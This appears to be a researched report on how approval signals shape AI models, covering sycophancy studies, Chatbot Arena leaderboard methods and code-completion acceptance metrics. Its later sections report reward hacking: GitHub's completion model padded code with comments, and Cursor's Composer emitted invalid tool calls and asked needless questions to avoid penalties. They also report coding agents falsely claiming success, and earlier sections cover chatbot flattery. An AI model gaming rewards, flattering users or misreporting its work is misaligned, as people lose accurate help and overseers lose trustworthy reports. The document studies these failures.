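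But more flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.41 for the default version and 3.76 for one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The other two versions, instructed to be more sycophantic than the default, were rated no higher than it. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, and the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effects of tone and disagreement.

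In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), extra flattery reduced approval. The 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. People found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot also flattered people and mostly offered arguments for what they were already inclined to do. But talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite.

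These experiments suggest that approval rises with agreeableness up to about the level of current models, then levels off or falls. User tests can therefore keep a company from making a model much more agreeable than that, but they still favor the default over a more accurate model that people enjoy less. This makes HH's win harder to explain, since HH was more flattering than the version before it. Users may have liked it for other reasons, because the engineers had also been trying to improve its science, coding and intuition. Users may also enjoy that much praise in one answer but find it irritating over a weekend.

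### After the rollback

OpenAI announced that problems such as sycophancy and hallucination could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. All three can provide information that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't.

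The first statement also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The evidence for these two changes is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to talk about personal matters with one of the three kinds of chatbot for three weeks or to a control group without one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and rated its conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Measuring long-term satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed this difference. A choice of personalities lets people pick the flattering one, and most people did so in the experiment with three chatbots.

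Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back only one update, to a version from late March with gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. That version was also one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described as too sycophantic.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a friendlier personality. Even if a company gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training, users' approval can still influence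 what it releases next.

Later models remain sycophantic, though the problem does not seem to be growing. In tests where agreeing half the time would be neutral, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time by default. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

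## Chatbot Arena: public votes between models tuned for votes

Chatbot Arena publicly compares models from many companies, whereas a company's A/B test compares versions of its own model and outsiders rarely see the results. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Developers quote its ratings when they launch models, and they often train those models on votes much like the ones that decide the ratings.

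### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how Chatbot Arena collects votes. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer it side by side under the names Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie, or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

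Arena fits the Bradley–Terry rule to these votes to give each model a rating. Beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never met can still be ranked through opponents they share. The scale comes from chess. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

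A lead of 1 in the reward scores used earlier equals a lead of 174 points in Chatbot Arena. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%.

Such ratings are relative, so they can rise without visitors becoming more satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 78% of the time, a gain of about 220 points. Yet visitors called both answers bad in 19.4% of votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. To find out why, the team studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Visitors had become harder to please, and the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Their comparisons stayed much the same. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share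 of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

### Training, private tests and the public vote

A model can go through three rounds of selection by human preference before it reaches its place on the leaderboard. The developer first trains the model on human comparisons, which may come from Arena itself, as did the votes used to train the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Next, the developer enters several unnamed variants on the site and releases the one that scores best, which is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of answers. Visitors then vote on the released model.

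Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated the private tests. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models is included. They found none from academic labs.

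Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs tested more models because they built more models.

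### What publishing the best of several is worth

Suppose that a developer enters m variants that are equally good at winning votes. Each variant gets n votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known. Chance alone then gives each variant's measured rating a standard error of about

347/√n points

This is 11 points with 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires. The developer publishes the highest of the m ratings, which on average exceeds the true rating by the following amounts.

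| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A lead of 22 points means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small difference that can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Because this lead is pure luck, it doesn't last. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the winning variant's original 1,000, the expected lead shrinks from 22 points to 7, and if it counts only the new votes, the lead disappears. LMArena's main reply is that the gain fades to nothing as new votes arrive. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

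Singh and colleagues expected a larger gain because real variants differ. They simulated variants with strengths averaging 1,200 points and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. If the scores are roughly normal, the first result implies a standard deviation of 27 points between variants, and the second implies 65. LMArena objects that the team chose the spread arbitrarily, and the estimated gain depends heavily on that choice.

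The team also ran a test on the real site, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is about what chance would produce. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, this gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real, but one pair is too little evidence to show how much variants usually differ.

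New votes don't remove a real difference between variants. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 46 points above the average. About 11 of these points are luck and will disappear in new votes, but the other 35 will remain.

LMArena welcomes this part of the gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful. But if the variants differ as much in appeal as in quality, as in the worked model, only half of the 35 points come from quality. The other half comes from appeal, and it will also show up in new visitors' votes because their tastes are much the same as those of earlier visitors.

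### Training on the site's conversations

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer can gain from Arena's data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

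| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data brings gains specific to Arena. LMArena answers that no person voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh's team chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and a model trained on Arena conversations might do better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters.

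The MMLU results are also weak evidence that the gains are narrow. A model can learn to write much better answers without learning more facts, which might well help people who never visit Arena. The experiment would have been more informative if people had judged the three models on requests from outside Arena.

A simpler reason to expect some advantage from recent data is that prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

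### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

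LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

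The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and the published battles suggest that voters liked this style. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so style doesn't necessarily explain all 30 places between them. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different version from the one voters had ranked.

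### What one vote can tell

Models from different companies already give similar answers to many requests, and they should become even harder to tell apart if the companies all train them to win the same votes. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) works out how this affects the value of a vote.

Suppose that voters prefer one model to another with probability p. The information in each vote, compared with a coin toss, is

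p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2 × (1 − p))

This is the KL divergence again, in nats. It can't exceed 0.69, the value when everyone prefers the same model. When p is close to 50%, it is about 2 × (p − 0.5)², so halving the margin divides the information by four. The last column of the table shows how many decisive votes are needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, using Lee's formula, 2.63/(p − 0.5)².

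| Preference | Rating gap | Information per vote | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 | No difference to detect |
| 51% | 7 | 0.0002 | 26,300 |
| 55% | 35 | 0.005 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 0.020 | 263 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.131 | 42 |

A vote between models at 75% is worth about 26 votes between models at 55%.

Lee then examined 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, voters preferred one model 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect this. But in six pairs the preference was no stronger than 60%, and the median pair among those needed about 500 votes. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, the median for such close pairs was nearly 1,900 votes, though there were only three of them. Neighboring models near the top of a leaderboard are likely to be even closer. By the formula,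 detecting a 52% preference takes about 6,600 votes.

These figures leave out ties, which are most common when models are closely matched. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among the near-equal ones, and the correlation between a pair's tie rate and its margin was −0.575. At a tie rate of 21.1%, it takes about 1,330 votes to get 1,050 decisive ones.

Voters don't necessarily have clearer preferences when they can test the answers. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs they compare, 41% of the 66 pairs that Lee examined were near-equal. Some may look close only because pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes were included.

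All of this concerns how models rank, which is not what a person choosing an answer needs to know. A near-tie on the leaderboard can hide choices that matter a great deal to the people making them. Suppose half of all users always prefer model A's letters and the other half always prefer model B's. The votes split evenly, so they don't show that either model is better liked overall, but each user gets the letter they prefer by choosing.

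A clear preference may give little information about quality. Suppose that voters pick model A 75% of the time if its answers are better than B's, and 70% of the time if its answers are worse but more attractively formatted. A few dozen votes will show that people prefer A. Finding out whether A's answers are better requires distinguishing 75% from 70%, and each vote provides only 0.006 nats of information about that, roughly a twentieth of what it provides about preference. This also assumes that both percentages are known in advance. If good formatting alone can also produce 75%, no number of votes can show whether A's answers are better.

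### Style control and other corrections

Arena tries to separate some of these effects statistically. *Style control* adds measurable features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Miroyan and colleagues added citation counts for Search Arena. With length as the only feature, the model becomes

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + g × (length of A − length of B)

The fit estimates g, the effect of length, together with the ratings. Suppose that model A beats model B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, and that A's answers are usually longer by enough to multiply its odds of winning by 1.35. The extra length accounts for 52 of the 100 points. Style control would leave A with a lead of 48 points, equivalent to winning 57% of the time.

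The correction can remove too much, because a longer answer may cover something the other one missed. It can also remove too little, because it works only for features that Arena measures. Arena can easily count headings, but it would need a fact-checker to detect invented evidence of the kind that fooled Wen's evaluators. The effects of style also vary by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that Arena found different effects for search in August 2025 and went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for the search leaderboard while it studied them.

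Style control changes the ratings but not the votes. A visitor who likes emoticons still votes for the answer that has them, and a developer who uses the raw votes as training data still trains the next model to use emoticons.

Arena also corrects for who votes and on what. Since July 2025, it has limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and has discarded conversations in which visitors try to identify the model. It gives less weight to pairs of models that are compared often, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

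In 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, which revealed two more biases. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects when it fits its scores and removes them. The second bias is an example of people judging an answer partly by what they have just been reading, which could also affect someone who asks the same chatbot for one draft after another.

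### The leaderboard in late 2026

Developers can still test several variants privately. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they receive the results, and a variant they don't release never appears on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time, but it has done neither. Instead, it marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the luck in the worked example, but not real differences in appeal between variants.

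The rules now address the Maverick problem more directly. A developer that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest.

Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. LMArena has defended this, saying that it is good when testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the service uses feedback from the site's visitors to give AI developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how models perform. Arena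 therefore sells to some of the companies whose models it ranks, and the analysis they buy can help them win more votes.

The newest leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. The Alignment Index, added in October, tracks failures such as taking unauthorized actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. A download is still a form of approval, since people can download a file with a mistake in it. False claims of completion measure quality more directly, if Arena can detect them reliably.

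These measures can have flaws of their own. Until September 2026, Agent Arena's steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

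## Code suggestions: accepting what was trained to be accepted

Arena's newer leaderboards score models partly by what people do with the output, a kind of signal that makers of programming tools have used for years. A code completion tool predicts what a programmer will write next and shows the prediction in gray at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it, and can edit or delete accepted code later.

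*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) analyzed two weeks of use of GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, by 535 programmers at Microsoft. In about 1,675 hours of coding, Copilot showed 168,807 suggestions and the programmers accepted 33,523, or about 100 suggestions and 20 acceptances an hour. They could also browse alternatives, but did so for fewer than 1% of suggestions. They therefore usually chose between accepting a single suggestion and writing the code by hand.

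Each Tab press also gives the company a record of what a programmer accepted. If the company trains the tool to make suggestions that programmers accept, programmers are then choosing among suggestions already selected for being accepted.

### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar and colleagues worked out when a tool should show a suggestion at all. Showing it saves time on average if the chance that the programmer accepts it is higher than

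(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check. Editing it after accepting it takes 5 seconds, while writing the code by hand would take 20, a difference of 15 seconds. The tool should show the suggestion if the chance of acceptance is above 3/15, or 20%. A one-word suggestion that takes as long to check as to type saves no time even if the programmer always accepts it.

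De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding the programmer of a function's name even though the suggested arguments are wrong. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a rejected suggestion is worthless.

Usage logs don't show most of these times. The team's best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion, so the team relied on the chance of acceptance, which is easier to predict. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, its main model scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time (an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing).

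Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is evidence about the programmer and the circumstances as well as about the code. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from the logs alone, and with 84% accuracy when they also knew what the programmer was doing, such as thinking or reading documentation. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Two of the best predictors were how often the programmer had accepted suggestions in the past week and which version of the editor they used.

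### Ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues also tested what would happen if a tool generated several suggestions and showed the one that programmers were most likely to accept. This is best-of-n with acceptance as the score. To predict acceptance, they trained a simpler model whose only inputs were the suggestion and the code before it. Its AUC was 0.701.

They took 164 short Python problems with known solutions. The candidates for each problem were the solution's first word or symbol, its first two, and so on up to the whole solution. None of the candidates contained a mistake, so the best choice was the complete solution.

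When the model was given only the problem description, it did not clearly favor any length. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, it usually favored short candidates. In more than 60 of the 164 problems, its top choice was among the shortest fifth of the candidates, and in at least 40 it was a single word or symbol.

The team notes that the model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short, and that the way it represents code may have biased the scores. No programmers saw the chosen suggestions, so the experiment shows which suggestions the model predicts programmers will accept, not how they would have responded.

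One reason to expect the same from people is that the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, since a later line can be wrong. Suppose a programmer needs five lines, each of which takes 10 seconds to type. Each suggestion interrupts them for 4 seconds, plus 1 second for every line they read, and they accept it only if every line is right. The tool can suggest one line at a time or all five together.

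| | Acceptance rate | Lines accepted per suggestion | Time saved over the five lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line right 95% of the time, suggested singly | 95% | 0.95 | 22.5 seconds |
| Each line right 95% of the time, suggested together | 77% | 3.9 | 29.7 seconds |
| Each line right 80% of the time, suggested singly | 80% | 0.8 | 15 seconds |
| Each line right 80% of the time, suggested together | 33% | 1.6 | 7.4 seconds |

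The acceptance rate favors single-line suggestions whether or not the tool is reliable, although five-line suggestions save more time when it is. Counting accepted lines per suggestion instead favors five-line suggestions, even when the tool makes so many mistakes that single lines would save more time.

*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions that Meta's internal tool displayed but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. On average, each multi-line suggestion displayed yielded nearly four times as many accepted characters as a single-line one. After Meta introduced multi-line suggestions, the share of keystrokes that the tool saved rose from 9% to 17%.

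### A higher acceptance rate from fewer suggestions

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by staying silent more often. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that Copilot could have hidden 52.9% of its suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones anyway. Out of 1,000 suggestions in their test data, programmers accepted 225. Hiding 529 would have removed 46 that they accepted, leaving 179 acceptances out of 471. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38%, while the number of accepted suggestions fell by a fifth. (The paper gives 45.6% for the new rate, because its formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions.)

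The software company JetBrains saw something similar when it added such a filter to its programming tools. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. With about 60 to 150 users in each group, the falls could be due to chance.

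Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its completion model itself to hold back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

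The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor used also took the suggestion's size into account. After users complained of too many suggestions, GitHub, which makes Copilot, likewise made its tool suggest edits to existing code less often. The last column of the table is the product of the companies' own figures, assuming they are relative changes.

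| | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's new model, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub's edit model, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub's edit model, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub's edit model, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release seems to have led programmers to accept many more suggestions. The others mostly showed them fewer suggestions they didn't want, which is a benefit when a tool interrupts someone 100 times an hour. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a tool is helping more or interrupting less.

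The rate at which programmers accept a model's suggestions may not show how much time it saves them. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared people programming with different language models. Those using the larger of two CodeLlama models spent less time coding than those using the smaller one, but they accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller model. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people accepted more from the model that saved them time.

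### From accepted to retained code

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimized Copilot's main completion model for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, the bias that Mozannar and colleagues had predicted. It changed the target and now also measures *accepted and retained characters*, meaning suggested code that stays in the file after the programmer accepts it.

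An early version of the new model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote completions that were too long and padded them with comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and says it fixed the problem by penalizing unnecessary comments. It doesn't explain which part of the reward had encouraged them. Counting the characters programmers keep would be slow to reveal the problem, because a comment can't break the program and deleting one takes effort, so a programmer who sees that it is useless may still leave it in.

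GitHub reports that its new model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If both figures are averages over all suggestions shown, programmers kept about 7% more characters from each suggestion they accepted. GitHub doesn't publish the starting levels or say how long code must last to count as retained. The new model also cut delay by 35%. Speed alone can increase acceptance, because a late suggestion may appear after the programmer has typed something else.

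Other data confirm that acceptance and retention can be far apart:

- *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), about a tool for writing automation scripts, gives an acceptance rate of 65.9%. The rate drops to 49.1% if it leaves out suggestions that users then deleted or changed by half or more.
- Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted completions from more than 1,100 programmers. Programmers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. They tended either to keep a completion nearly whole or to delete it, and seldom repaired it.
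- Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalyzed the recordings from *The RealHumanEval*. Only 13.7% of accepted completions were still intact at the end of a task, and programmers had discarded 62.2%.

The last figure comes from short laboratory tasks and excludes very short completions, so it may not reflect everyday work well. But all three figures suggest that many programmers press Tab to try a suggestion out. Retention then reflects a second decision, which they make after seeing how the code fits and perhaps running it.

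This second decision may be less informative for text that nobody can run. Davalos and Zhang also studied people who wrote stories and essays with AI suggestions, and 93% of the characters these writers accepted remained in the final draft. One possible reason is that faulty code fails when the programmer runs it, while writers have no comparable test for a sentence. But the writers and programmers differed in other ways, and the writers' suggestions were short and may simply have been good.

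### Retraining every five hours

Cursor also makes a coding agent, Composer, which edits files and runs commands on its own. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on users' responses. Cursor releases a version of Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks the result on a set of tests. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours. This resembles the loop of picks and retraining in image generation, except that Cursor also penalizes the model for outputs that users dislike.

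In Cursor's A/B tests, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, which may itself have pleased users. Like GitHub's figures, these come from the company itself, which didn't give baselines or sample sizes.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue an instruction in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, ordinary attempts tended to be penalized, so training made them less common. Invalid calls were never penalized, so they took up a growing share of Composer's responses to these tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

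The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a risky edit could earn a penalty but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions instead of editing. Cursor had used the same incentive on purpose in its completion model, where showing nothing earns 0 and a poor suggestion earns less. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but Composer's reward did not limit how often it asked, and Cursor writes that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

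### Which faults users can notice

Cursor argues that users provide some protection against such tricks. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users with work to do are "less forgiving". Each attempt to exploit the reward then "essentially becomes a bug report".

This requires users to notice the fault and the reward to reflect their response. Users who wanted an edit and got a needless clarifying question could see the problem, but the reward didn't penalize Composer for it. Cursor caught the fault through its own monitoring, and could correct it because it was visible once someone looked. Cursor's argument is weaker for faults that users don't see.

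*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when the user objected to something, and found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these, misunderstood what the user wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, for example by claiming success too early, and written faulty code in 18%. Some cases involved more than one fault. Users therefore catch many serious problems, including false claims. They are especially well placed to notice a broken instruction or a misunderstanding, because they know what they asked for. But Tang and colleagues counted only faults that users objected to in the conversation, so the figures don't measure how many went unnoticed.

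Security holes are easier to miss, because a program with one can do everything its user asked. *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), links coding sessions to the code that programmers saved to their projects. Programmers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Yet an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per saved line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code.

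The two kinds of session may have involved different people and tasks, so this doesn't prove that lighter checking caused the difference. Baumann and colleagues say the higher retention could mean either that the agent's code was better suited to the task or that users examined it less closely. Either way, a company that rewards its agent for edits that stay in the code would score the less secure sessions higher.

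Composer's feedback also comes too early to reflect some mistakes, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. If a mistake takes a week to cause trouble, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer versions. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, where feedback is less frequent but concerns a finished result. That should expose more of the mistakes that appear when parts of a program run together, but it won't help with a security hole that nobody looks for.

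Running the code helps people find faults, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran it and still missed many once the model had been trained to pass simple tests like theirs.

### Accepting without checking

Programmers can also miss faults they would have recognized if they had paid attention. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with 55 students in an introductory Java course. The students solved a programming problem with a completion tool that suggested one line at a time. Without telling them, the researchers had the tool occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that decreased a counter when it should have increased. Students who accepted such a line failed an attention check.

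Students who pressed Tab more often failed many more of these checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself. Suppose two students can't tell good lines from bad ones and accept suggestions without reading them, one 90% of the time and the other 20%. The first will fail about 90% of the checks and the second about 20%. To measure judgment, the team would have to compare how often each student accepted misleading lines with how often that student accepted ordinary ones.

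The other results were weak. Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26), and those who failed more checks did only slightly worse on the problem (−0.17). Accepting a bad line also isn't always careless. Students immediately changed or deleted what they had accepted after about half of their Tab presses, and the team counted these cases as rejections. The 2026 JetBrains paper cites earlier research in which professional programmers also accepted code first and checked it later.

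When programmers accept suggestions and never check them, a company that trains on acceptance will reward mistakes. Suppose a programmer reads 70% of suggestions carefully, rejecting every wrong one, and accepts the other 30% unread. A wrong suggestion then has a 30% chance of acceptance. Under the reward that Cursor used to illustrate its completion model, showing it earns 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 on average, compared with 0 for showing nothing, so training would favor showing it. Assigning the reward after the programmer has run the code would turn these acceptances into penalties, provided that the run exposes the mistake and the programmer removes it.
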